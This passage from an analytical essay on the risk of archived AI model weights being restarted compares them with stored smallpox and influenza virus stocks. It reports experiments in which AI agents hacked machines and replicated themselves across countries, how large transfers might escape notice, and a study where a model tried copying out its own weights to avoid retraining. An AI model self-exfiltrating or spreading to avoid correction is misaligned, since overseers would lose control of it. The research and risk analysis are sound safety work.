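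A copy started by an AI can also start another copy. In one Palisade demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B began on a rented machine in Canada with a single prompt, and copies of it then took over machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers stopped it. That was a single run. In the larger set of experiments, the 122-billion-parameter model succeeded 19% of the time at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If the steps were independent, about one attempt in a thousand would have completed all three.

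Palisade and Anthropic both told their agents to spread, so their tests don't show whether an AI would do so unasked. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. They also report that the British institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as the measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

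All of that concerns models copying themselves. A model that finds the stored weights of another, perhaps its own predecessor, has less obvious reasons to start them, though it might need a helper for its current task. For now, an AI seems more likely to be used by a person who wants to restart a model but lacks the skill than to decide on a restart itself.

An AI model might refuse to help that person. GPT-5.4 refused Palisade's request 46 times out of 82, and Opus 4.6 refused 4 times out of 40, but that request included breaking into a computer. Someone who asks for help running a model already on their own machine is asking for ordinary technical support, and the assisting model would have little reason to refuse unless it recognised the file as dangerous.

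### Weak targets and conspicuous transfers

Critics have attacked the replication experiments mainly for being too easy. Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote on X that Anthropic's experiment "was engineered to succeed". The experiment used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. A program driven by an AI model had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials, but smaller open-weight models did not complete the sequence. Kurtzer objected that Anthropic's own software launched the programs, that the programs had instructions to spread and that the machines required no password.

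The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records another objection, that the controlling model ran elsewhere, so the experiments did not show self-replication at all. The criticism is fair as it applies to spreading, and Anthropic's researchers accept much of it. As Saxton notes, they call these results an upper bound because of the open connection and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

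Palisade's targets were also easy to attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues largely agree. Their machines had no firewall for web traffic and no intrusion detection, each application kept login details where real ones rarely do, and the prompt named the target. The researchers think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding vulnerable machines that have a GPU and are reachable from the internet.

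These weaknesses matter much less for the first restart of a stored copy, because its holder does not have to break into anything. It also makes no difference whether the AI that sets the model up runs on the same computer or somewhere else. Soft targets inflate the estimate of how far a model would spread afterwards (g in the simple model of risk) more than they inflate λ.

The other common objection is the size of the transfer. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an expert said that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small computer worm, and that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos needs too many resources to replicate feasibly. Moving hundreds of gigabytes through a company's monitored network would also attract attention.

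The strength of this objection depends on the network. Sending Palisade's 119 GB over a line of 10 megabits per second would take 26 hours, and most offices would have a chance to notice. In a data centre that handles AI models all day, a transfer of this size is normal. Palisade's agents completed each replication in 30 to 60 minutes. They also used several transfer methods, so there was no single pattern to look for. Restarting a copy that is already on the machine where it will run produces none of this traffic.

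In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* judged that AI systems had shown the ability to persist, meaning to keep themselves running against efforts to stop them, only in laboratories. Taken literally, this is consistent with the later replication results. Palisade, the Toronto group and Anthropic all worked on machines that they controlled, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did not move their own weights. But within eight months researchers had seen more of the sequence in the laboratory. Palisade's chain combined the break-in, the transfer and the restart, and it crossed the public internet. It would now be wrong to infer from the February assessment that the technical steps are still missing.

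### Small models and frontier models

A person can now restart a small open-weight model with little technical difficulty. The file is public, the software and harness are free, and one rented GPU is enough. Reactivation depends on whether somebody wants it and whether the model is still good enough to be worth the trouble.

An AI acting alone lacks either access or ability, depending on the hardware it targets. Current open models can already complete the installation more than half the time on machines with proper GPUs, but access to those machines is scarce. Cheap household devices may be easy to access, but the models that fit on them make mistakes when they have to carry out all the steps in sequence. GLM-5.2 did complete the sequence, but it is larger than the 26-billion-parameter model that already ran very slowly on 15 TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman expect models of up to 30 billion parameters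 to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the historical rate. They also expect that any resulting population would take days to double.

To run a frontier model, outsiders would first need its file, which they do not have. If a copy has leaked, they would also need a cluster of dozens of GPUs and the software to run the model across them, which still rules out most individuals and every device in an ordinary home. Air and colleagues add that a capable system could get around the hardware requirement by training a smaller model to imitate the large one, though the result would be a different and probably weaker model.

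These obstacles protect against outsiders. The company that built the model already has the file, the GPUs and the inference software, so an employee or an internal AI agent would need only the right permissions to restart an archived frontier model. That would be easier for them than setting up a small model on a TV box would be for an outsider.

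## How the danger of a stored model changes as it ages

A stored weights file stays the same while the world around it changes. Hardware gets cheaper, people write better harnesses, defenders fix the flaws the model could have exploited, and developers release stronger models. In the simple model of risk, these changes affect the reactivation rate λ, the harm a running copy does, and the baseline H₀, which is the harm somebody could do without the copy.

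### Cheaper hardware

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. At that rate, the hardware cost of running a given model halves roughly every two years and eight months. Renting GPUs for a model with 5 trillion parameters now costs about $550,000 to $1.1 million a year. In a decade it would cost $40,000 to $80,000 a year, so many more people could afford to restart the model.

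The price of a given level of ability falls much faster than the cost of running an old model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year, partly because newer models need less computation. At that rate, the same performance would cost between 1/125 and 1/1,000 of its original price after three years, while running the original file would still cost a little under half of what it did at the start. Someone who only wants that level of ability therefore has less reason each year to use the old file.

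The same distinction applies to home computers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in August 2025 that a gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag may be longer in real use, because developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks. But these are new, small models, and the old frontier models still don't fit on such a GPU. A year after the June 2023 version of GPT-4, Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, scored slightly higher than it in a ranking based on users' preferences. Epoch AI lists that version of GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 900 GB at four bits per parameter.

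λ also falls over time as drives fail, custodians lose passwords and old inference software stops working on new processors.

### More ability from the same weights

Bengio and colleagues note that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. Developers refine a model for specific tasks, or let it use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before answering. People can do both with weights saved years ago, and can also put the old model in a better harness.

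In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek took a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, released four months earlier, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on answers written by DeepSeek's much larger R1 model. This did not require repeating the original training. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's own chat version scores 47% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and DeepSeek's version scores 62%.

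DeepSeek needed a stronger model to produce those answers, and anyone with such a model could use it instead. Improving an old model this way makes most sense when it has another advantage, such as fitting on one GPU or lacking safeguards. Still, a custodian can't rely indefinitely on a safety test done when the file went into storage. A model that failed at hacking in 2024 might succeed with the harnesses and fine-tuning methods of 2026.

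### How quickly the frontier moves on

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. It indicates how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model can run.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months, with the best public models reaching up to 27 hours. At that rate, the horizons of the best models would double five times in 18 months, a factor of 32, while that of an unmodified stored model would stay the same. If a developer archived a 27-hour model in November 2026 and the trend continued, the best models of May 2028 would have horizons of 864 hours,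 or about five months of full-time human work.

The factor of 32 depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. METR (2026) found a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025, which would give a factor of only 6. Allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task changed the doubling time by less than 10% in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026). A change of that size would put the factor between about 23 and 47. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that affects all models equally would cancel out when comparing an old model with a new one.

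Naam (2026) makes a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times longer than those OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, stored models will become obsolete more slowly in practical work than METR's trend implies.

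The faster trend is probably a better guide to hacking than to most other work. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It is similarly easy to check whether a break-in succeeded, but harder to check whether an attempt to persuade a victim to send money would work.

A 32-fold difference in task length doesn't make an old model 32 times less harmful, and the old model may also improve. If better harnesses and fine-tuning quadrupled the length of the tasks it could handle over those 18 months, the difference would be 8-fold.

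### The cost of training an equivalent

An old file also matters less when others can cheaply train a model that is just as capable. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly that cost falls. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, then related capability C to training compute F:

C = k log F + b

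Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the training methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). With central values of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, the factor is about 6. After three years, an equally capable model would need about 1/216 of the original compute.

Suppose the computing for the original training run cost $100 million. Better methods would reduce the bill to about $463,000, and cheaper hardware would bring it down to about $211,000. Many companies and some criminal groups could afford that.

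However, the estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had suitable data on only three model families, all from Meta, and these gave yearly factors from 1 to 50. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an earlier estimate of about 3. At that rate, an equivalent model would need 1/27 of the original compute after three years.

The savings may also be smaller for people with small budgets. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes an analysis that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency from 2012 to 2023. Changes whose benefit depended on the scale of training contributed a factor of 2,700, while changes that helped at every scale contributed a factor of only about 2.6. Someone trying to reproduce a large model with a small training run might therefore save much less than the average trend suggests.

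A newer model can match an older one with much less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Ten months later, Z.AI released GLM-4.7, which scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's capability index after training with about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations, or 7.5 times fewer. This is only one pair of models, and both compute figures are estimates.

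If all these trends stayed constant, a stored model would compare with newer ones as follows.

| Age of the file | Cost of running it | Cost of the same performance from newer models | Compute to train an equivalent | Frontier time horizon compared with the file's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 77% | 10–20% | 1/6 | 10 times |
| 18 months | 67% | 3–9% | 1/15 | 32 times |
| 3 years | 46% | 0.1–0.8% | 1/216 | 1,024 times |

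The first three numerical columns compare costs or compute with those on the day of storage. The three-year row is the least reliable because small errors in a yearly rate compound.

As equivalent models become cheaper to train, H₀ approaches the harm the stored model could do, so deleting the archive achieves less. Virologists face a related problem with viruses that laboratories can rebuild from a published genetic sequence. But a developer retraining an AI model also needs data, skilled staff and the newer methods, which companies may keep secret. Cheaper training also does little to reduce the marginal risk of a model that resisted control, since an equally capable model might not share that tendency.

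### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner recommends making the most of "adaptation buffers", the periods between a dangerous ability's first appearance in a few frontier models and its spread to almost anyone who wants it. During a buffer, defenders can fix software, restrict dangerous materials and prepare for attacks. Toner considers this more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to prevent the spread entirely.

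The buffer is short. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. *How far behind are open models?* reports a similar gap of four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months on private ones. The private results are probably the better guide to real ability because developers can't tune their models to questions they haven't seen.

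A stored copy of a closed model is most valuable to a thief while no open-weight model can do the same things. If the thief posts the file online, everyone gets those capabilities sooner. Once comparable open-weight models exist, another leaked copy adds much less to most kinds of misuse. For those kinds of misuse, a developer's archive needs its strictest protection in the first year or so.

The buffer reduces harm only if defenders use it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given ability at a given level of spread. In the simple model of risk, this mainly means lowering h. Stopping the spread is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, because copying a weights file requires only storage space. The Knight First Amendment Institute has published an argument that nuclear nonproliferation was at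 least somewhat enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is scarce.

### Harms that fade and harms that last

A stored model's hacking ability is most dangerous when it exceeds the defenders' ability to find and fix flaws. If a company fixes the flaws that a newer model finds in its software, an older model will probably find fewer it can exploit. Defenders can also run the old model against their own systems before an attacker does. If the model is closed, its developer would have to give them access or run the tests itself, which is one reason to keep an archived copy.

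This protection depends on installing the fixes, so a small hospital that never patches its ten-year-old equipment remains vulnerable. The best models also help defenders only if defenders have access to them and use them at least as effectively as attackers do.

Other harms depend on whether the model is good enough for the task, regardless of what newer models can do. A convincing fake sexual image remains convincing after better image generators appear. Working instructions for making a biological weapon would still work years later. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. If one of those models could provide that help, a stored copy without its safeguards could probably still provide it in 2035.

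Researchers have not measured how quickly each harm fades. The table gives the direction one would expect if the frontier keeps advancing.

| Harm | What it depends on | Effect of ageing |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into well-maintained systems | Finding flaws before defenders | Fades fairly quickly |
| Breaking into neglected systems | Owners not installing fixes | Fades slowly |
| Fraud | Victims and filters failing to recognise it | Fades partly |
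| Fake sexual images | Images looking real | Does not fade |
| Help with biological weapons | Instructions working | Does not fade unless other defences improve |

Suppose that cheaper hardware raises λ, the rate of restarts, by 30% a year. Total expected harm over ten years would be 2.8 times that of the first year if the harm from each restart halves every year, as it might for hacking, and 43 times if it stays constant. Both rates are illustrative, and λ could instead fall as people lose interest in an old model.

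These totals leave out H₀, so they overstate what an old file adds when a newer model would give the same help. But a newer model may refuse requests that the old one accepts.

### A very capable stored system

Hacking tools may be a poor guide to a future AI system that could plan for months, acquire money and improve itself. Such a system could catch up after a restart by reading about recent events, adopting a current harness and training a stronger successor with newer, cheaper methods. It might also exploit weaknesses in people and institutions, which change more slowly than software. If it could outmanoeuvre every government when it was stored, it would still be able to after a few years on a disk.

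The opposing argument is that the same progress would have produced much stronger competitors. If METR's trend held for three years, frontier models would have time horizons about a thousand times longer than the stored system's. Defenders could use them to find the restarted system and block its access to computers and money. The system would still have to catch up, and doing so would make it easier to notice.

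Neither argument has been tested, and which is right depends partly on whether people can reliably direct the newer systems. If they can, those systems are a defence that did not exist when the old model was stored, but more capable systems that also act against their operators' wishes offer no such protection.

The danger also depends on whether AI progress continues. Bengio and colleagues think progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically between now and 2030. If it stopped, a stored frontier model would remain near the frontier while the hardware to run it kept getting cheaper. An international ban on building stronger models could have the same effect. If governments imposed one because an existing model had proved too dangerous, the archived copy of that model might remain the most capable AI system in the world, and defenders would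 have nothing stronger to use against it.

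## The debate over smallpox stocks and the return of a stored influenza virus

AI companies have not stored dangerous models long enough to show how often people restart them or what happens afterwards. Virologists have a much longer record, because laboratories have kept frozen viruses since the mid-twentieth century. Smallpox has survived only in storage since the late 1970s, and governments still disagree about whether to destroy the remaining stocks. An influenza virus that had disappeared in the 1950s came back in 1977 and spread around the world.

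### From eradication to two repositories

Smallpox, which is caused by the variola virus, killed up to 30% of the people who caught it, according to *Smallpox*, an overview by the World Health Organization (WHO). Asher (2026), in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, gives an estimate of 300 million deaths in the twentieth century alone. WHO stepped up its vaccination campaign in 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

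The last person known to have died of smallpox was Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England. She worked on the floor above a laboratory that studied the virus, fell ill in August 1978 and died in September. Her mother also caught the disease but survived, and isolation and vaccination stopped it from spreading further. Investigators concluded that the virus had come from the laboratory, but how it reached Parker is still disputed.

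Laboratories around the world then destroyed their stocks or handed them over, as The Independent describes. Officially, the virus now exists only at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at VECTOR, a Russian state virology centre near Novosibirsk. According to Weinstein (2011), in *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?*, the American collection holds 450 isolates (separately collected samples) and the Russian one about 150. The Russian samples include several unusually virulent strains that the Soviet Union collected as potential weapons.

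### Thirty years of postponement

WHO originally planned to destroy both collections in 1993, but The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox* recounts that the United States and other developed countries wanted them for research. Kreeger's *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists* reports that in September 1994 a ten-member WHO committee agreed unanimously that the danger of an outbreak or a biological attack outweighed the scientific benefits. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, set a new date of June 1999.

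The Assembly has put off destruction ever since. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001 and 2003) records the first extensions, and the 2019 document of the same title covers the later ones. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* gives the current position.

| Year | What the Assembly did |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Set June 1999 as the date for destruction |
| 1999 | Allowed "temporary retention" until 2002 at the latest |
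| 2002 | Extended the retention for further research |
| 2007 | Ordered a review of the research and inspections every two years |
| 2011 | Reaffirmed the plan to destroy the stocks, but set no date |
| 2016 | Asked advisers to review the need for live virus, given advances in synthetic biology |
| 2019 | Considered up to five more years of research |
| 2024 | Endorsed keeping the virus, with a review in 2029 or sooner |

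In 2011 the Assembly still intended to destroy the virus eventually. Its 2024 decision went further than the earlier postponements by accepting its advisers' view that the virus should stay in storage for research on smallpox and mpox, a related disease formerly called monkeypox.

Independent experts inspect the repositories for WHO. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* explains that inspectors usually visit after a laboratory has shut down for annual maintenance, when they can enter areas that are hard to reach while staff are handling live virus. WHO publishes the inspectors' reports without the sensitive details. Inspectors visited VECTOR from 3 to 8 November 2025 and CDC from 27 April to 1 May 2026. At CDC, WHO (2026) found continued compliance with international standards and nothing that needed immediate correction, but requested a plan for further improvements.

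The system has had lapses. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, a gap of more than twice the required interval. One of CDC's smallpox freezers was out of order for four months in 2021, according to a post on FluTrackers, an internet forum about infectious diseases.

Neither repository has caused a known outbreak in the about 80 repository-years since the mid-1980s, but that is too short a record to show that the risk is very low. If each repository had a reactivation rate λ of 0.037 a year, there would still be a 5% chance of no outbreak in that time. The chance of an outbreak from either site in the next five years would be 31% at that rate, compared with 1% at the rate of 0.001 a year assumed earlier for AI models. The record is compatible with both rates, but the inspections give a separate reason to think the true rate is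 low.

An AI archive has an even shorter record. By the same test, a single archive that has gone five years without a harmful restart could still have a rate as high as 0.6 harmful restarts a year.

### The case for destroying the stocks

As long as the smallpox virus exists in a laboratory, somebody could release it by accident or steal it. Countries no longer vaccinate the general public, so most people have little or no immunity. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, count 70 reported leaks of various pathogens between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 caused cases in the community and 29 caused deaths. The rate of leaks cannot be calculated from this count because nobody knows how many laboratories handled these pathogens without a leak. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes the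 risk from such accidents as "clear but small".

*Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* (Lane, 2011) also makes the political argument that terrorists or hostile governments might point to the American and Russian stocks to justify developing their own biological weapons. Lane thinks the two countries have lost "the moral high ground" by keeping the virus and should destroy it, as the Assembly has repeatedly asked.

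Destroying the official stocks would also help investigators if smallpox ever returned. They could rule out CDC and VECTOR and look for an undeclared source, provided other countries believed that the two repositories had destroyed everything. Lane goes further and argues that everyone would know a new case was deliberate, but a forgotten sample could also cause an accident.

Supporters of destruction also say that the research is largely finished. Scientists have the virus's complete genome, and manufacturers make smallpox vaccines from vaccinia, a related virus, so they do not need variola. Asher cites a 2010 WHO-commissioned review that found no essential public health purpose for the stocks. Donald Henderson, who led the eradication campaign, told The Independent, "Let's destroy the virus and be done with it". The People's Health Movement, a network of health campaigners, has repeatedly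 called for the stocks to be destroyed. In *Smallpox eradication*, it doubts whether existing vaccine stocks would be sufficient or reach people fairly in an outbreak.

### The case for keeping them

WHO's advisers have changed their minds about how far research still depends on live virus. In 2018 most thought that developing safer vaccines required no work with live virus beyond the studies already approved, and they were divided about diagnostic tests. But most still wanted live virus for developing antiviral drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved the first smallpox drug, tecovirimat, that July, and the advisers wanted a second drug that worked differently in case the virus became resistant to the first.

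By October 2023 they considered access to live virus essential. WHO's *根除天花* (2024), the Chinese text of a report to WHO's Executive Board, gives their reasons. In some mpox patients, the virus had become resistant to tecovirimat during long treatment. A newer Russian drug worked similarly to tecovirimat, and another drug had safety problems that would probably limit its use. Immunity to smallpox was also declining worldwide, and more people had weakened immune systems.

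The research has also helped against mpox. During the outbreak that began in 2022, with more than 92,000 confirmed cases in 116 countries, some governments used vaccines and drugs developed for smallpox. Lewis (2023), who headed WHO's smallpox secretariat, lists a Russian drug and a Russian vaccine that came from the live-virus programme and were licensed in late 2022. It is less clear how much of this benefit depended on variola itself, since the vaccines used against mpox come from vaccinia.

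Weinstein hopes that studying variola will also help scientists understand the human immune system, and warns that destroying the stocks would end that research permanently. Weinstein also argues that destruction would provide only "an illusion of safety", because laboratories could recreate the virus or something very like it. These arguments weaken each other, because if scientists could recreate the virus when they needed it, destroying the stocks would harm research less but also protect people less.

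Researchers have already synthesised horsepox, a virus related to smallpox. WHO's advisers concluded that advances in synthetic biology had increased the risk of smallpox returning. WHO forbids attempts to make live smallpox virus from DNA, and it bars laboratories outside the two repositories from holding more than 20% of the virus's genome.

There may also be samples that no government knows about. In 2014, workers preparing to move a laboratory found vials from the 1950s in a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Bethesda, Maryland, as Worthy News' *Vials of smallpox virus found where they shouldn’t have been* reported. Of the 16 suspect vials, six contained virus that could still infect people, including one strain that scientists had not seen before. After CDC analysed the vials, WHO staff and other witnesses watched their destruction.

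Supporters of keeping the virus cite the NIH vials, because a hidden sample might cause an outbreak for which doctors would need better drugs. But the official stocks reduce the danger from hidden samples only if they lead to better tests, drugs or vaccines. The vials also support the case for destroying the stocks, since they show that even a leading research institution can lose track of a deadly virus for half a century.

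Both sides would find it easier to agree if they knew how much of the risk of smallpox returning came from the official stocks, but nobody has a reliable estimate. Destroying the samples in the two repositories would remove most of the risk if those samples account for 90% of it, but would achieve little if 90% comes from hidden samples and synthesis.

### The influenza virus that came back in 1977

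In February 1976 David Lewis, a US Army recruit, died of swine influenza at Fort Dix in New Jersey. Tests found 13 more cases in hospital and over 200 milder infections, according to Burke (2024) in *How an accidental virus release triggered 1977's 'Russian flu'*. The virus belonged to the H1N1 subtype, which had killed an estimated 50 million people in the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and laboratories elsewhere began their own H1N1 research. But the Fort Dix virus never spread beyond the base.

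A different H1N1 virus appeared in northeast China in May 1977 and was spreading through the Soviet Union by November. Rozo and Gronvall (2015) report in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* that 3,280 cadets at the US Air Force Academy, 76% of the total, fell ill within nine days. But the virus was milder than typical seasonal influenza, killing about 5 people per 100,000 rather than 6, and it mainly affected people aged 26 or younger.

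Older people were largely immune because they had caught the virus before. In 1978 the microbiologist Peter Palese and colleagues cut up the virus's genetic material and compared the fragments with those of other strains. The pattern was almost the same as that of human H1N1 viruses from around 1950, which had stopped circulating in 1957. Rozo and Gronvall later compared a surface protein and found that the 1977 virus's version was 98.4% identical to that of strains collected between 1948 and 1951.

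Influenza viruses mutate constantly as they spread. If this one had been infecting people or animals for the previous 27 years, it would have changed far more. Storage in a laboratory freezer is a much more likely explanation than freezing in nature, which some scientists suggested. A genetic study in 2010 dated the most recent common ancestor of the 1977 samples to April or May 1976, within months of the Fort Dix outbreak.

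### How the virus got out

Rozo and Gronvall consider three ways the virus could have left storage. The first is a deliberate release, which they think unlikely. The Soviet Union had a large biological weapons programme, and the virus mostly infected people of military age, but experts do not believe that the programme seriously pursued influenza as a weapon.

A laboratory accident is more plausible. WHO ruled it out at the time because the Soviet and Chinese laboratories it consulted said that they had never kept H1N1 or had not worked with it for a long time. That is weak evidence, since a laboratory that had caused a pandemic would have had good reason to deny it. Rozo and Gronvall raise the better objection that a single accident does not easily explain why the virus appeared in three parts of China at almost the same time.

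They favour the explanation that a vaccine trial went wrong. Many of the 1977 samples grew poorly at higher temperatures, a common trait of viruses weakened for live vaccines. Researchers in both countries had been testing such vaccines. Chi-Ming Chu, China's leading influenza expert, told Palese that the virus came from trials in which researchers exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1. The researchers may have used a vaccine that was not weak enough, or infected the recruits on purpose to see whether another vaccine protected them.

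Later authors have been more certain. Burke and Schleunes (2024), in *A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic*, argue that scientists thawed old H1N1 strains because they feared a pandemic, and caused one by doing so. Dhawan and colleagues attribute the pandemic to an accidental release during laboratory work. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* leaves open whether the cause was a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. Rozo and Gronvall still seem right that nobody can settle the matter without new evidence, since the most specific account comes from a private conversation.

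Their paper was part of a dispute over gain-of-function research, in which scientists give viruses new or stronger abilities. Rozo and Gronvall thought the 1977 case would be much less relevant to that research if it resulted from a failed vaccine trial. Furmanski replied in *The 1977 H1N1 Influenza Virus Reemergence Demonstrated Gain-of-Function Hazards* that it makes no sense to separate the risks of vaccine development from those of the basic research behind it.

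In both the trial and the accident accounts, researchers took a dangerous virus out of storage for legitimate work and then lost control of it. For stored AI models, that shared pattern matters more than which account is correct. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* recounts that in April 1976 a meeting of WHO experts had already urged extreme caution with live vaccines made from the Fort Dix strain, because some researchers were planning to develop them.

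### Copies, vials and custodians

Nobody appears to have systematically tested whether the arguments about stored viruses apply to stored AI models, so what follows is reasoning by analogy. The analogy is weakest for copying. A laboratory needs living cells, trained staff and safe facilities to make more of a virus, and the virus can mutate as it grows, whereas anyone who has a weights file can copy it exactly on an ordinary computer.

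An inventory of files is much less informative than an inventory of vials. The people who witnessed the destruction of the smallpox vials found at the NIH in 2014 could be sure that those vials no longer existed, but someone who watches a company wipe a drive learns nothing about copies on other drives. Hidden copies are therefore a more serious problem for AI than for smallpox, although physical samples can also go unnoticed for a long time, as the NIH vials did.

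Copies can also leave an archive by mistake. In 2005, routine test samples sent to laboratories in 18 countries turned out to contain H2N2, an influenza virus that people born after 1968 were unlikely to be immune to. CDC and WHO told the laboratories to destroy the samples. A developer could similarly upload the wrong checkpoint to a public platform, but a request to delete it would be much harder to enforce because people could already have copied the file.

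Open-weight models have no equivalent of the two-repository system for smallpox. An old open model is more like H1N1 in 1976, when virologists in many countries had samples in their freezers and could each decide whether to use them.

The moral argument also depends on how well outsiders can check what a custodian does. WHO can send inspectors to Atlanta and Novosibirsk, but a developer cannot yet prove that it has deleted a model. If a government deleted a dangerous model to set an example, its rivals might not believe it. For the same reason, if the model later reappeared, investigators could not rule out the developer's archive as the source.

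### Harm after a release

Smallpox and influenza are dangerous mainly because they spread from person to person, but a restarted AI model may not spread at all. In the simple model of risk, g is above d for a virus that people are not immune to, while g is probably close to zero for most AI models today. The arguments for destroying smallpox therefore apply most directly to an AI model that could spread faster than defenders could stop it, or do catastrophic harm in some other way.

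Even a virus does not always spread far, and doctors in Birmingham stopped smallpox after two cases. WHO estimated in 2019 that countries held 600 to 700 million doses of smallpox vaccine. Its advisers would give them first to patients' contacts and emergency workers. The AI equivalent would be finding the first running copy quickly.

A stored virus can become more dangerous over time, as people who are immune to it die and children without immunity are born. That is why the 1977 virus infected the young. A stored model's hacking ability, by contrast, usually becomes less useful over time. There could be exceptions, for instance if a company stopped screening for an old model's tricks because nobody had used the model for years.

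### Restarts by people preparing for an emergency

The 1977 outbreak suggests that λ could rise suddenly when people become alarmed. Suppose a rogue AI causes a serious incident, and companies and research institutes respond by restarting old models of a similar design to test their defences. Some might give the models tools or internet access to make the tests realistic. Each organisation would have a sensible reason for its experiment, as the vaccine researchers did in 1976.

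If 40 organisations each held one such model and λ was 0.001 a year, the chance of at least one harmful restart in a normal year would be 4%. If the alarm raised λ to 0.05 for a year, the chance would be 86%. These rates are illustrative. The earlier warning about AI containment was about the period after emergency measures end, but the influenza case suggests the emergency itself could be just as dangerous.

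Some restarts could go wrong because researchers mistakenly believe they have made the material safe. Dhawan and colleagues describe how manufacturers used a virus collected in 1938 to make vaccines against Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a disease of horses and people. The manufacturers did not always kill all of the virus, and their vaccines repeatedly started outbreaks until the early 1970s. Similarly, a laboratory might restart a model after training it to refuse dangerous requests, without knowing that it still has harmful abilities that further training could bring out.

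Stored viruses are safer than stored models in one respect, because a virus in a vial does nothing until a person thaws and grows it, whereas a scheduled program can restart a model without anyone deciding to.

### Research without spare copies

Smallpox researchers can often use a genome sequence or a related virus instead of the live virus. Gavi's *Can an ancient virus be brought back to life?* (2026), which discusses smallpox DNA from two people buried in Chile, explains that recreating the virus would require deliberate laboratory work. With an AI model, the stored information is itself the dangerous object, because anyone with suitable hardware and software can run a complete weights file.

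A custodian could keep test results, records of the model's behaviour or part of the weights instead of a full copy. WHO's 20% limit on variola DNA is a rough precedent for keeping part of the weights, since an incomplete set normally won't run. But many questions about an AI model can only be answered by running it, particularly whether a new monitoring system would catch it.

That is a good reason to keep one well-guarded copy, but not to give copies to every laboratory that wants to study the model. WHO allows work with live variola only in the two repositories and only with its permission. AI researchers could work under similar rules without travelling, by sending requests to a model on its custodian's servers.

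The possibility of recreating a destroyed copy is a weaker argument for keeping a model than for keeping a virus. Laboratories could in principle recreate a particular virus from its published genome, but retraining produces a different model, which might not share the old one's tendency to resist control. If that tendency is what made the old model dangerous, deleting the last copy could remove a danger that would be hard to reproduce. It would also remove the best specimen for studying that tendency.

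### The closest match to smallpox

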